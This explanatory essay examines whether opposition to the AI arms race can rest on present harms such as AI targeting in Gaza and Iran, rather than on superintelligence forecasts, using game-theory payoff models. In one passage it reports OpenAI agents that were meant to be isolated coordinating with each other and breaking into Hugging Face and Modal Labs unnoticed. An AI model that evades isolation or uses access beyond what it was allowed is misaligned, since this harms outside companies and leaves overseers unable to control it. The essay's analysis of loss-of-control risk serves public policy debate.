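# Can the case against the AI arms race rest on present harms rather than predictions of superintelligence?

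## What is the AI arms race, and why do its opponents disagree about the reason to oppose it?

The AI arms race is the competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to deploy more capable artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals, above all for military power. In a parallel commercial race, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to train, release and sell more capable AI before their competitors. People who oppose these races give two different reasons. Many expect the competition to lead to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, and expect it to kill everyone if its makers cannot control it. Others object to present harms, meaning the damage that AI systems now in use are causing or have caused to people such as civilians in war zones or those under surveillance. They think these harms are enough reason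 to oppose racing, even if AI never becomes much more capable than it is today.

### What the governments want

The United States government calls its AI policy a race. The main policy document, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), has "Winning the Race" on its cover. In its introduction, three senior officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and they compared the contest to the space race. Most of the plan deals with lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies, and controls that keep advanced chips from rivals. In a short passage on the armed forces, the White House urged the Defense Department to adopt AI aggressively and to negotiate agreements that would give it priority access to private computing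 in a national emergency. The White House also acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why an advanced model produced a particular output, which makes such models hard to use in defence, and it proposed a research programme on the problem.

Six months later, on 9 January 2026, the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, issued three memoranda. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In the strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth directed the whole force to become "AI-first" and wrote of an "AI arms race" in which "speed wins". He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He told officials to weigh risks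 as if the country were at war, and he created a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He gave procurement officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that a supplier's usage rules could not bar a legal military application.

The strategy has seven flagship projects. One, Agent Network, covers AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result). Another gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. Hegseth acknowledged the trade-off, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. He did not say which failures he had in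 mind.

Chinese officials denounce fearmongering and "vicious competition" over AI, according to the news outlet GZERO Media, while China presses on with open-source models, which anyone can download and which have no kill switch. Their worries about AI have little to do with doomsday. Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, wrote an essay about AI as a threat to the Communist Party's grip on the country and as a tool for foreign spies. GZERO Media nonetheless describes the US and Chinese governments as both intent on supremacy. On the military side, Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, pointed to China's four-legged "robot wolves", which can fire weapons and were shown at an exercise. He also pointed to the largest militaries' efforts to give AI a bigger role in command.

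American and Chinese officials met in May 2026 to discuss AI. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, still saw neither government as prepared to slow down, because each worries that restraint would give the other an advantage. They also denied that AI is a race with a finish line, an idea that comparisons with the space race encourage.

### Where the two races meet

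The companies compete over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. They compete partly for money. GZERO Media notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving towards a stock-market listing while they spend huge amounts of money, much of it borrowed, on data centres. Conviction seems to be another motive. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Cal Newport writes that talking to sources connected to the companies led him to believe that a commitment to futurist ideas explains much of their more irresponsible behaviour.

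A company can compete in the commercial AI race without any interest in weapons, but armed forces buy what it makes. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, each commercial release sets a deadline for a military one. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a US National Defense University analysis by Annett and Giordano, describes the planned use of Grok, a commercial language model from Elon Musk's company, on classified and unclassified military networks. The Pentagon has also boasted of using Anthropic's Claude and Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, according to *Apologies to Caligula*, a Common Dreams opinion column hostile to the war in Iran.

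Military AI also draws on commercial money and hardware. Hegseth planned to use the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI, and the Action Plan's emergency agreements would give the military priority access to commercial computing. In an interview, Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow pointed out that a Russian drone that reportedly killed three civilians in Ukraine in the summer of 2026 carried a widely available Nvidia chip.

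The overlap is only partial, though, as two kinds of military technology show. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or plans, which a person then has to approve. The Israeli army used one such system, Lavender, to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to reporting cited in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Sparrow's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that soldiers launch towards an area where they expect air-defence radars. It circles by itself, and when someone switches on a radar, it homes in on the radar and crashes into it. Armies have long had weapons of this kind, and the Harpy needs nothing like a frontier model to find a radar.

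People disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Some would include any "fire and forget" missile, while others reserve the word for something closer to the AI agents that companies now sell. A modern anti-tank mine can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and Sparrow finds it hard to worry much about that. He was unsure whether even the drone in Ukraine counted as autonomous. The New York Times had called it fully autonomous, but a person had decided it should attack gas tanks and had pointed it towards a particular filling station.

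### From a one-sentence statement to an open quarrel

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. The signatories asked the world to make "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction risk here means the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. The scenario usually given is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

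Four researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, disagreed with the emphasis on extinction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that a superintelligence could in principle wipe out humanity. They judged it very unlikely, because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and upkeep, and because fully automating the economy would take a long time, giving people many chances to intervene. They also objected to multiplying a small probability by an infinite loss, because this ranks extinction above every other problem, just as Pascal's wager (believe in God, since hell would be infinitely bad) ranks faith above everything else in life. They argued that people do not set priorities that way, and that most AI researchers do not either, or they would have stopped work.

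Their main complaint was that making extinction a global priority would take effort away from surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effect of AI on workers, because governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many risks. This is the distraction claim, which has recurred in the debate ever since. They did not use it to argue against racing. They wanted research on extinction to continue at a modest level, and they disliked the idea of governments controlling AI research as tightly as they control nuclear weapons.

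People worried about loss of control gained an example in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, worked out how to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Jesse Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. The loss of control was small and temporary, since people found out and could still act. Newport, who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, blamed negligence and expects more such "cyber mayhem" rather than catastrophe. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

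The dispute became public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to get there first because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He asked the laboratories to coordinate, and Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes him suggesting "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Despite his accusation, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported. He feared that growing pressure would force a company to cut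 corners. He also warned about competition between countries, saying on Fox News that an arms race "would be disastrous", a remark that The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses* quoted in order to attack it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him the next day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that the number was his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate. Hubinger called the risk from current models low.

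That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower development in both the United States and China, though he acknowledged how hard it would be to slow development in China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him. President Trump immediately rejected the idea, saying the United States might lose its lead; GZERO Media quotes his summary, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Sacks, one of the officials behind the Action Plan, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would protect it from competitors.

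Critics on the left were also suspicious, for other reasons. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Natasha Lennard (2026) declined to guess whether the executives believed their own warnings. Either way, she wrote, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid the harms people already know about, and it arrived just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She recalled that the heads of the major AI companies had also signed the 2023 statement. The Nation objected that speculation about AI slipping out of control leaves out AI that fully obeys its masters. By its account, Lavender did what its users wanted. Jacobin presented its interview with Sparrow as a reminder that AI is already killing people. Sparrow, who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, was more measured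 about the Ukrainian case, but he expected machines to take over more and more decisions about targets unless people band together to prevent it.

### The three positions

Lennard's article suggests that present harms are enough. Applied to the arms race, the argument is that AI already does enough damage, and that competition between states or companies causes enough of it, to justify opposing that competition even if superintelligence never appears. Quaranto argues this way against the military race, citing the financial cost, the loss of human control and accountability, and a study of war games in which AI-supported decision-making tended towards aggressive escalation. The remedy he discusses is a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, a goal that more than 120 countries have endorsed and the United States opposes.

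Other opponents of the race think forecasts are indispensable. They can accept every present harm that Lennard lists and still doubt that these harms justify a halt to more capable models, since laws on particular uses might deal with them. For these opponents, the reason to halt is what later models could do. Hubinger says today's models pose a low risk of extinction, so his case rests almost entirely on systems that nobody has built yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the position starkly in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kritski and Almeida defend a milder, political version. They argue that governments tend to restrain a technology once people fear something extreme from it, and cite nuclear arms control and the 1972 convention against biological weapons. The extreme outcomes they have in mind come from military systems that operate beyond effective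 human oversight, which need not be superintelligent.

Defenders of racing reply that falling behind would be worse, even if AI does harm or might escape control. In his remark about imperfect alignment, Hegseth concedes that something may go wrong and accepts that risk for the sake of speed. People who are afraid of AI can reason in much the same way. By Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff keep racing because they expect a less responsible company to win otherwise. The argument for keeping an American lead over China is the same, with countries in place of companies.

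## What must an argument against racing prove, and which steps need a forecast?

Defenders of racing can accept every report of harm from AI and still want their own side to win. To answer them without relying on superintelligence, an opponent has to establish four claims:

1. AI systems now in use do serious harm.
2. Racing causes that harm or makes it worse.
3. The benefits of racing do not outweigh the harm.
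4. Restraint is possible, and it would reduce the harm.

Evidence from past events can largely establish the harm and its cause. Claims about the benefits of racing and the effects of restraint need predictions, but these can be modest and need not involve superintelligence.

### What would count as proof

Investigators can use witnesses, documents and computer logs to find out whether AI does serious harm. They may struggle to separate an AI system's role from that of its users, but a forecast would not help them with that. The argument does need one modest prediction, that the harm will continue, because harm that has ended may be a reason to compensate the victims but is no reason to oppose racing now. That prediction is usually reasonable. For example, an army that used a targeting system in its last war will probably use one in its next.

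To show that racing is to blame, the opponent has to compare the world as it is with one in which states and companies did not compete, which nobody can observe. The best substitute is to look for decisions that competition changed, such as a safety test that a company skipped because a rival was about to release a model. Such evidence is hard to get, but it concerns the past, so someone who expects AI to stop improving tomorrow could still find it convincing.

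The benefits of racing lie mostly in the future, so denying them requires a prediction. Hegseth wants AI for wars that the United States has not yet fought. Defence planners routinely try to answer questions such as whether faster targeting would deter an attack, and they need no view about superintelligence to do so. Some supporters of racing make much bolder predictions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can) might be "permanently left behind". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him and disagrees. A reader who, like Newport, considers superintelligence a fairy tale should doubt this benefit as much as the danger. That doubt helps the argument from present harms by removing the largest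 benefit claimed for racing, but it leaves the smaller ones, since AI short of superintelligence may still help an army win a battle.

Some opponents would refuse to weigh benefits against harm. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military advantage, so an army cannot justify such attacks by pointing to deterrence. But this reasoning supports only ending the unlawful attacks, not ending the competition between two countries over AI.

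People do not always build whatever is useful. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts lists nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning among the valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern about safety or ethics. Countries barely pursue the genetic modification of humans, although it could make them more competitive, and as far as she knows they never explicitly agreed to avoid it. A man in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

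Her list shows that restraint happens, but not that it always helps. It includes an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. It also includes nuclear and biological weapons, though she added that these may not be useful. To apply such cases to AI, an opponent of racing has to predict that AI resembles them in the ways that matter. The opponent also has to predict what competitors would do, because one company's refusal to sell to an army protects nobody if another company takes the contract.

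### Three demands

How much opponents have to prove depends on what they demand. On 15 June 2026, a coalition of rights groups, researchers and technology workers called for an end to AI in the kill chain, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*. In Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, the coalition asked companies to stop selling decision-support systems for choosing human targets, and to refuse contracts with any army or armed group that may be violating international law. It also asked them to stop selling language models for other military decisions until meaningful human control and real accountability are possible. It asked states to stop using AI for targeting and to disclose how they use it in war.

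The signatories' main examples are from Gaza and Iran. They cited reports that the United States and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours of their attack on Iran, though they acknowledged that much about AI's precise role remains unclear. Their case doesn't depend on AI becoming more capable. They object even to systems that work as designed, because they think an officer who has to approve targets that quickly becomes a rubber stamp.

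The demand to end AI targeting also requires less proof about racing. In Access Now's press release *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, Marwa Fatafta called the militarisation of AI a "race to the bottom", but the demand doesn't depend on that claim. If AI targeting leads to unlawful killing, ending it would help whether or not competition led armies to adopt it. Present harms can therefore support the demand on their own, as long as the evidence from Gaza and Iran holds up and the armies would have killed fewer people without AI.

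The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", not an immediate slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The main premise of their letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is a forecast that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

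This forecast is bolder than the prediction that present harms will continue, but the signatories do not have to be sure of it. They want the option of slowing down, and a moderate chance of needing that option is reason enough to create it. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, signed although he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. He thought it would be negligent to have no plan.

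In September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the companies to pace development together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Their case was helped by OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman calling it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The letter called such behaviour a "warning shot". A warning shot matters mainly because of what may follow it, so the lawmakers were using the incidents as evidence for a forecast, and the damage already done was a smaller part of their complaint.

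Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noticed the same ambiguity in the employees' letter, where they wrote of time to "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models that break out and hack companies, while the signatories were thinking of future AIs that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and approved of it because it let people with different beliefs sign.

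Present harms can support only part of this demand. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good reason for tighter security and more oversight. But a way to slow all frontier development would do little for someone an existing system has already harmed. To want it, a person has to expect newer models to do more damage than current ones. They might expect only that agents will get a little better at hacking each year, which is well short of predicting superintelligence.

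The third demand came earlier. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against dangerous uses of advanced AI, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists job losses, lost civil liberties, threats to national security and possibly human extinction as reasons for the ban.

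AI already contributes to some of these problems, but the signatories want to ban a technology that nobody has built. If superintelligence is impossible, banning it will not protect civilians from AI-assisted air strikes. Present harms might persuade someone that AI companies are careless, but to support this ban, that person must also believe that the companies could build superintelligence and that it would be dangerous. The condition of public support has a somewhat different basis. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that the companies had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable. People can have a right to a say even if extinction is unlikely, but they need one here mainly because superintelligence would change their lives so much, which is also a forecast.

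### When would a selfish state hold back?

Even a sound moral argument may not change what a government does, so it helps to ask when restraint would serve a state's own interests. Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back, with payoffs made up for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gets 3 for taking the lead, minus *h*, the harm it bears from racing. The other state gets −4. If both race, neither gains a lead, and each gets −*h*.

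| One state's payoff | *h* = 2 | *h* = 3.5 | *h* = 5 | *h* = 2, plus a shared catastrophe cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| It holds back while the other races | −4 | −4 | −4 | −6 |
| Both race | −2 | −3.5 | −5 | −4 |

When *h* is 2, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would have got if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing language models, applies it to autonomous weapons in a scenario where a defence minister would most like to speed up while the rival keeps to a limit. If both speed up, they end up in a dangerous arms race.

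When *h* is 3.5, a state should do whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 0 and racing yields −0.5. If the rival races, racing yields −3.5 and holding back yields −4. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, and it has two stable outcomes, in which both states hold back or both race. When *h* is 5, holding back is best whatever the rival does. A state's incentives change when *h* passes 3 and again when it passes 4, so present harms could in principle give states enough reason to stop, without any forecast of superintelligence, if those harms were large enough and the racing states bore them.

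With *h* back at 2, suppose that if either state races, both also face an expected loss of 2 from catastrophe. An expected loss is the damage multiplied by its probability, so this could be a 1 per cent chance of losing 200. A state that races alone now gets −1, so holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back. Against a rival that races, though, a state gets −4 by racing and −6 by holding back. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so it would not affect this comparison even if it were a hundred times larger. In this example, the fear of catastrophe gives both states a reason to make a treaty but neither a reason to stop alone.

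The LessWrong post reaches the same result with a formula. Suppose winning the race is worth *W*, losing control does harm *D*, and the winner loses control with probability *p*. If the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. If the rival races, racing remains the better choice unless the winner is certain to lose control.

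The case for stopping alone is stronger under other assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely. A second racer therefore adds to the danger, and the harm from catastrophe no longer cancels out. The paper gives racing a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with low uncertainty about the technology, pausing is the best reply to a pause under its formulas once the harm from catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Pausing becomes the best reply to racing at about 8.9 times. At the higher of the paper's two uncertainty settings, which it describes as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. So a government that doubts superintelligence is possible has less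 reason to race for it. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants the ban.

All these examples also assume that both sides would rather hold back together than race together. Many defenders of racing would deny this, because they think everyone gains from faster progress. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two reckless players do better in each round than two careful ones, if nothing goes wrong. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 points each, while two reckless players can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual caution therefore has the higher expected score only when the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent. An opponent of racing cannot assume that both sides already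 want to stop, and has to establish it from the evidence about harm and benefit.

A larger problem for the argument from present harms is that *h* includes only harm to the racing state. The June 2026 signatories are concerned mainly with people in Gaza and Iran. Officials in Washington can regret deaths there without counting them as harm to the United States. Suppose racing does 6 units of harm, 2 at home and 4 abroad. Someone who counts every victim equally will subtract all 6, but the racing state subtracts only 2 and keeps racing. Campaigners can try to bring some of the foreign harm into *h* through courts, sanctions, voters or staff. In April 2026, for instance, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse to let the US government use the company's AI in classified military operations. People who predict extinction don't need to persuade a government to care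 about foreigners, because its own citizens would die too.

### The security dilemma

The choice to race also depends on what each state believes about the other. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote a well-known article on the problem in 1978. Suppose that two neighbouring countries want neither a war nor a lead over each other, and one installs a decision-support system so that it can respond faster to a missile attack. The other cannot be sure that the system is only for defence, because it could also help to plan a surprise attack. So the second country installs a similar system, and each side now has less time to check whether an alarm is false.

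In the example where *h* is 3.5, this kind of suspicion is enough to make both states race, although both would rather hold back. More proof of harm would do little to stop them, since they already agree that racing is bad. Each needs a way to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as such a trust dilemma, and the LessWrong post names verification and assurance as the hard part of any agreement.

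The same post quotes two people who doubt that such an agreement could last. Aschenbrenner thinks "breakout", in which one side abandons the deal and rushes to superintelligence, would be too easy. Hunter Ash, who says he is about as far from an AI safety advocate as possible, points out that a country can build nuclear weapons and keep them unused as a deterrent. He argues that building superintelligence would be the same act as using it, and a country that had held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Both objections are serious for a treaty on superintelligence. They are weaker against limits on the targeting software that armies use now, because a country that discovered cheating would probably have time to catch up. Inspectors might still find software harder to look for than missiles.

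### Can people race when racing does not pay?

Katja Grace goes further and doubts that the incentives favour a race. Her 2022 essay began with a classic arms race, where weapons cost one unit to build and the better-armed side takes ten units from the other, so each side does best to build. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses everything. A player who builds alone now expects to lose one unit, so each player should do what the other does. Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers, and she argued that nobody should assume AI fits the first game.

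She also built a spreadsheet in which holding back is the better choice even against a rival racing at full speed. In one of its settings, AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and a player who puts everything into safety gives up any chance of winning. But half of that safety work benefits the rival and makes its victory much less dangerous, so the player does better by losing to a safer rival than by winning without safety. Her friends objected that even a small chance of shaping the whole future might justify racing, and she conceded that the question was complicated.

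In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 article for Time, Grace compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully. One person considers sprinting, which could drown them all, because Bob might sprint and would be less careful. Grace added that the racers' interests are not everyone's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter a great deal to researchers and investors, but most other people have little reason to care.

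Companies and governments say they are racing and behave accordingly, but Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that racing can still be a bad strategy. Rival cities might each hurry to drag a wooden horse through the gates before the others do, without knowing whether it contains treasure or enemy soldiers. She thinks the distinction between racing and having good reason to race matters because leaders use the race to justify imposing heavy burdens on other people and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both justifications require that racing actually be in the racers' interest, not just that leaders believe it is.

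Opponents of racing who rely on present harms can use this distinction too. When Hegseth writes that "speed wins", he shows that he is racing, but he still has to show that speed wins. But Grace's own examples depend mostly on the chance that AI destroys the racer, which is a forecast. Without that forecast, her opponents can accept the distinction and reply that racing benefits the racing country, which gets the lead while other people suffer much of the damage.

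## What harm has military AI already done, and how sure is AI's part in it?

People in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine have died in attacks that armies planned or carried out with the help of AI. It is much harder to say how many would have lived without the AI. Armies keep most targeting records secret, so the public evidence consists of a few official statements, accounts from anonymous soldiers and officials, and inferences from signs such as the pace of bombing.

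### Gaza

Israeli officers called an 11-day conflict in Gaza in May 2021 their country's "first AI war", according to Davis Vanguard's *Automated Warfare Raises Alarms Over AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza* (2025). The two best-known systems, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, drew wide attention only during the much longer war that began in October 2023. Common Dreams reported that Gospel proposes buildings to bomb, sometimes dozens in a day, and that Lavender proposes people to kill. A former intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation called Gospel "a mass assassination factory".

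Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to choose targets. The magazine shared their accounts with The Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the two publications' stories are not independent evidence.

By these accounts, Lavender uses surveillance data to score each of Gaza's residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The army meant it to find members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. Officers told +972 Magazine that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war, when the program marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked those people and alerted the army when they went home,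 often to their families.

The officers complained as much about the rules as about the software. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why it had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. That check could not catch a male civilian whom Lavender had marked by mistake. The army also reportedly allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas member, although in the past it had not authorised any civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. An article on Newswav repeats this claim along with the army's denial.

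The army disputes this account. When the reports came out in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as merely a database. In a statement that year on its AI tools, it said that nobody could rely solely on Lavender's database to identify a person as a legitimate target, and that AI was not "the sole basis" for choosing targets. It says officers also follow manual procedures and the software cannot replace an intelligence analyst. Some of this is compatible with what Abraham's sources told him about how officers worked under pressure, since the army was describing its rules. Even a 20-second look at a file arguably counts as a second basis for the decision. Apart from what Lavender is, the main disagreement is about whether the human checks were thorough enough to find mistakes.

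Other reporting supports the officers on this point. A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, found that senior Israeli officers had argued fiercely about the quality of AI-gathered intelligence and whether the machines' recommendations got enough scrutiny. These arguments began years before the war. Some critics inside the army thought AI had sped up the killing. Gaza's health officials had counted 45,000 dead by then, more than half of them women and children, but they did not separate civilians from fighters.

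Arab News reports that Israeli analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. That peak is about 730 times the earlier average rate, but an army that has just gone to war looks for more targets with or without AI, so the software probably explains only part of the rise.

Reports on Lavender usually put its error rate at about 10 per cent, which would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list were wrongly marked as militants. The 10 per cent has to be a share of the people on the list, not of everyone in Gaza, because a tenth of the territory's around 2.2 million inhabitants would be more than 200,000 people.

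The 3,700 is a rough estimate of how many people were wrongly listed, not of how many died, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The estimate depends heavily on who counts as a militant, for example whether a police officer on the Hamas government's payroll does. Its precision also depends on how many names the army checked. If, for example, the army had checked 100 names at random and found 10 mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5 to 17.5 per cent, or roughly 2,000 to 6,500 people.

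More importantly, an error rate for Lavender doesn't count bystanders. If the army bombed 1,000 correctly identified junior militants and killed the maximum number of civilians allowed each time, it would kill 15,000 to 20,000 civilians. This is not an estimate of what happened, since a strike could kill fewer than the maximum. But if the officers' account is right, a more accurate Lavender would not have protected these civilians, because commanders had decided in advance to accept their deaths.

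In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a former British army officer named Daniels, who has contacts in the Israeli military, said that Israeli targeting officers were apparently content with an 80 per cent probability that a target was correct. If every target scored exactly 80 per cent and the scores were reliable, one in five would be wrong, twice the error rate usually cited for Lavender. The same investigation quotes a man named Obeid, who said that the army relied on AI-generated information when it killed his family and did not check who else was in the building. Although he would know who died, he could hardly know how the army chose the building.

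### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from more than 156, in Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026), to nearly 200 children and teachers, in Hehir's *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026). Arab News gives at least 168, and *Kill Chain*, an essay later published in revised form in The Guardian, gives between 175 and 180. Some of these figures are minimums, so they conflict less than they seem to. Most of the dead were children, and according to *Kill Chain* most were girls between seven and twelve.

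An American inquiry found that the school had separated from a neighbouring military compound years earlier, but that the targeting data still listed it as part of the compound. According to Moffett's summary of the findings, officials blamed the old data and not a fault in the technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who blamed people. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was probably a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the building was a military target, and this conclusion holds whether or not AI was involved.

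American commanders have confirmed that they used AI in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led it, spoke of "a variety of advanced AI tools" that cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but he did not name the tools. According to Air Force Times, the forces used Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Washington Post reported that in the first 24 hours Maven produced hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets.

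The United States has not disclosed whether any of these tools played a part in the Minab strike. According to *Kill Chain*, journalists in the first days mostly asked whether Claude had selected the school, and members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defence about AI's role in the strikes. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said she still could not tell what had caused the strike. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a Democracy Now! interview, she complained that militaries often use AI to "launder accountability", because outsiders cannot verify whether a decision began with a machine's recommendation.

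*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that the question about Claude was too narrow. It says AI could have contributed without producing the faulty intelligence, because it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers make judgements. Someone who has to clear hundreds of targets in a day has little time to compare an old database entry with a recent satellite image. This is plausible but remains an inference, since a planner with an out-of-date map could have made the same mistake without AI. To confirm it, investigators would need to show that officers working more slowly would have looked at the school again.

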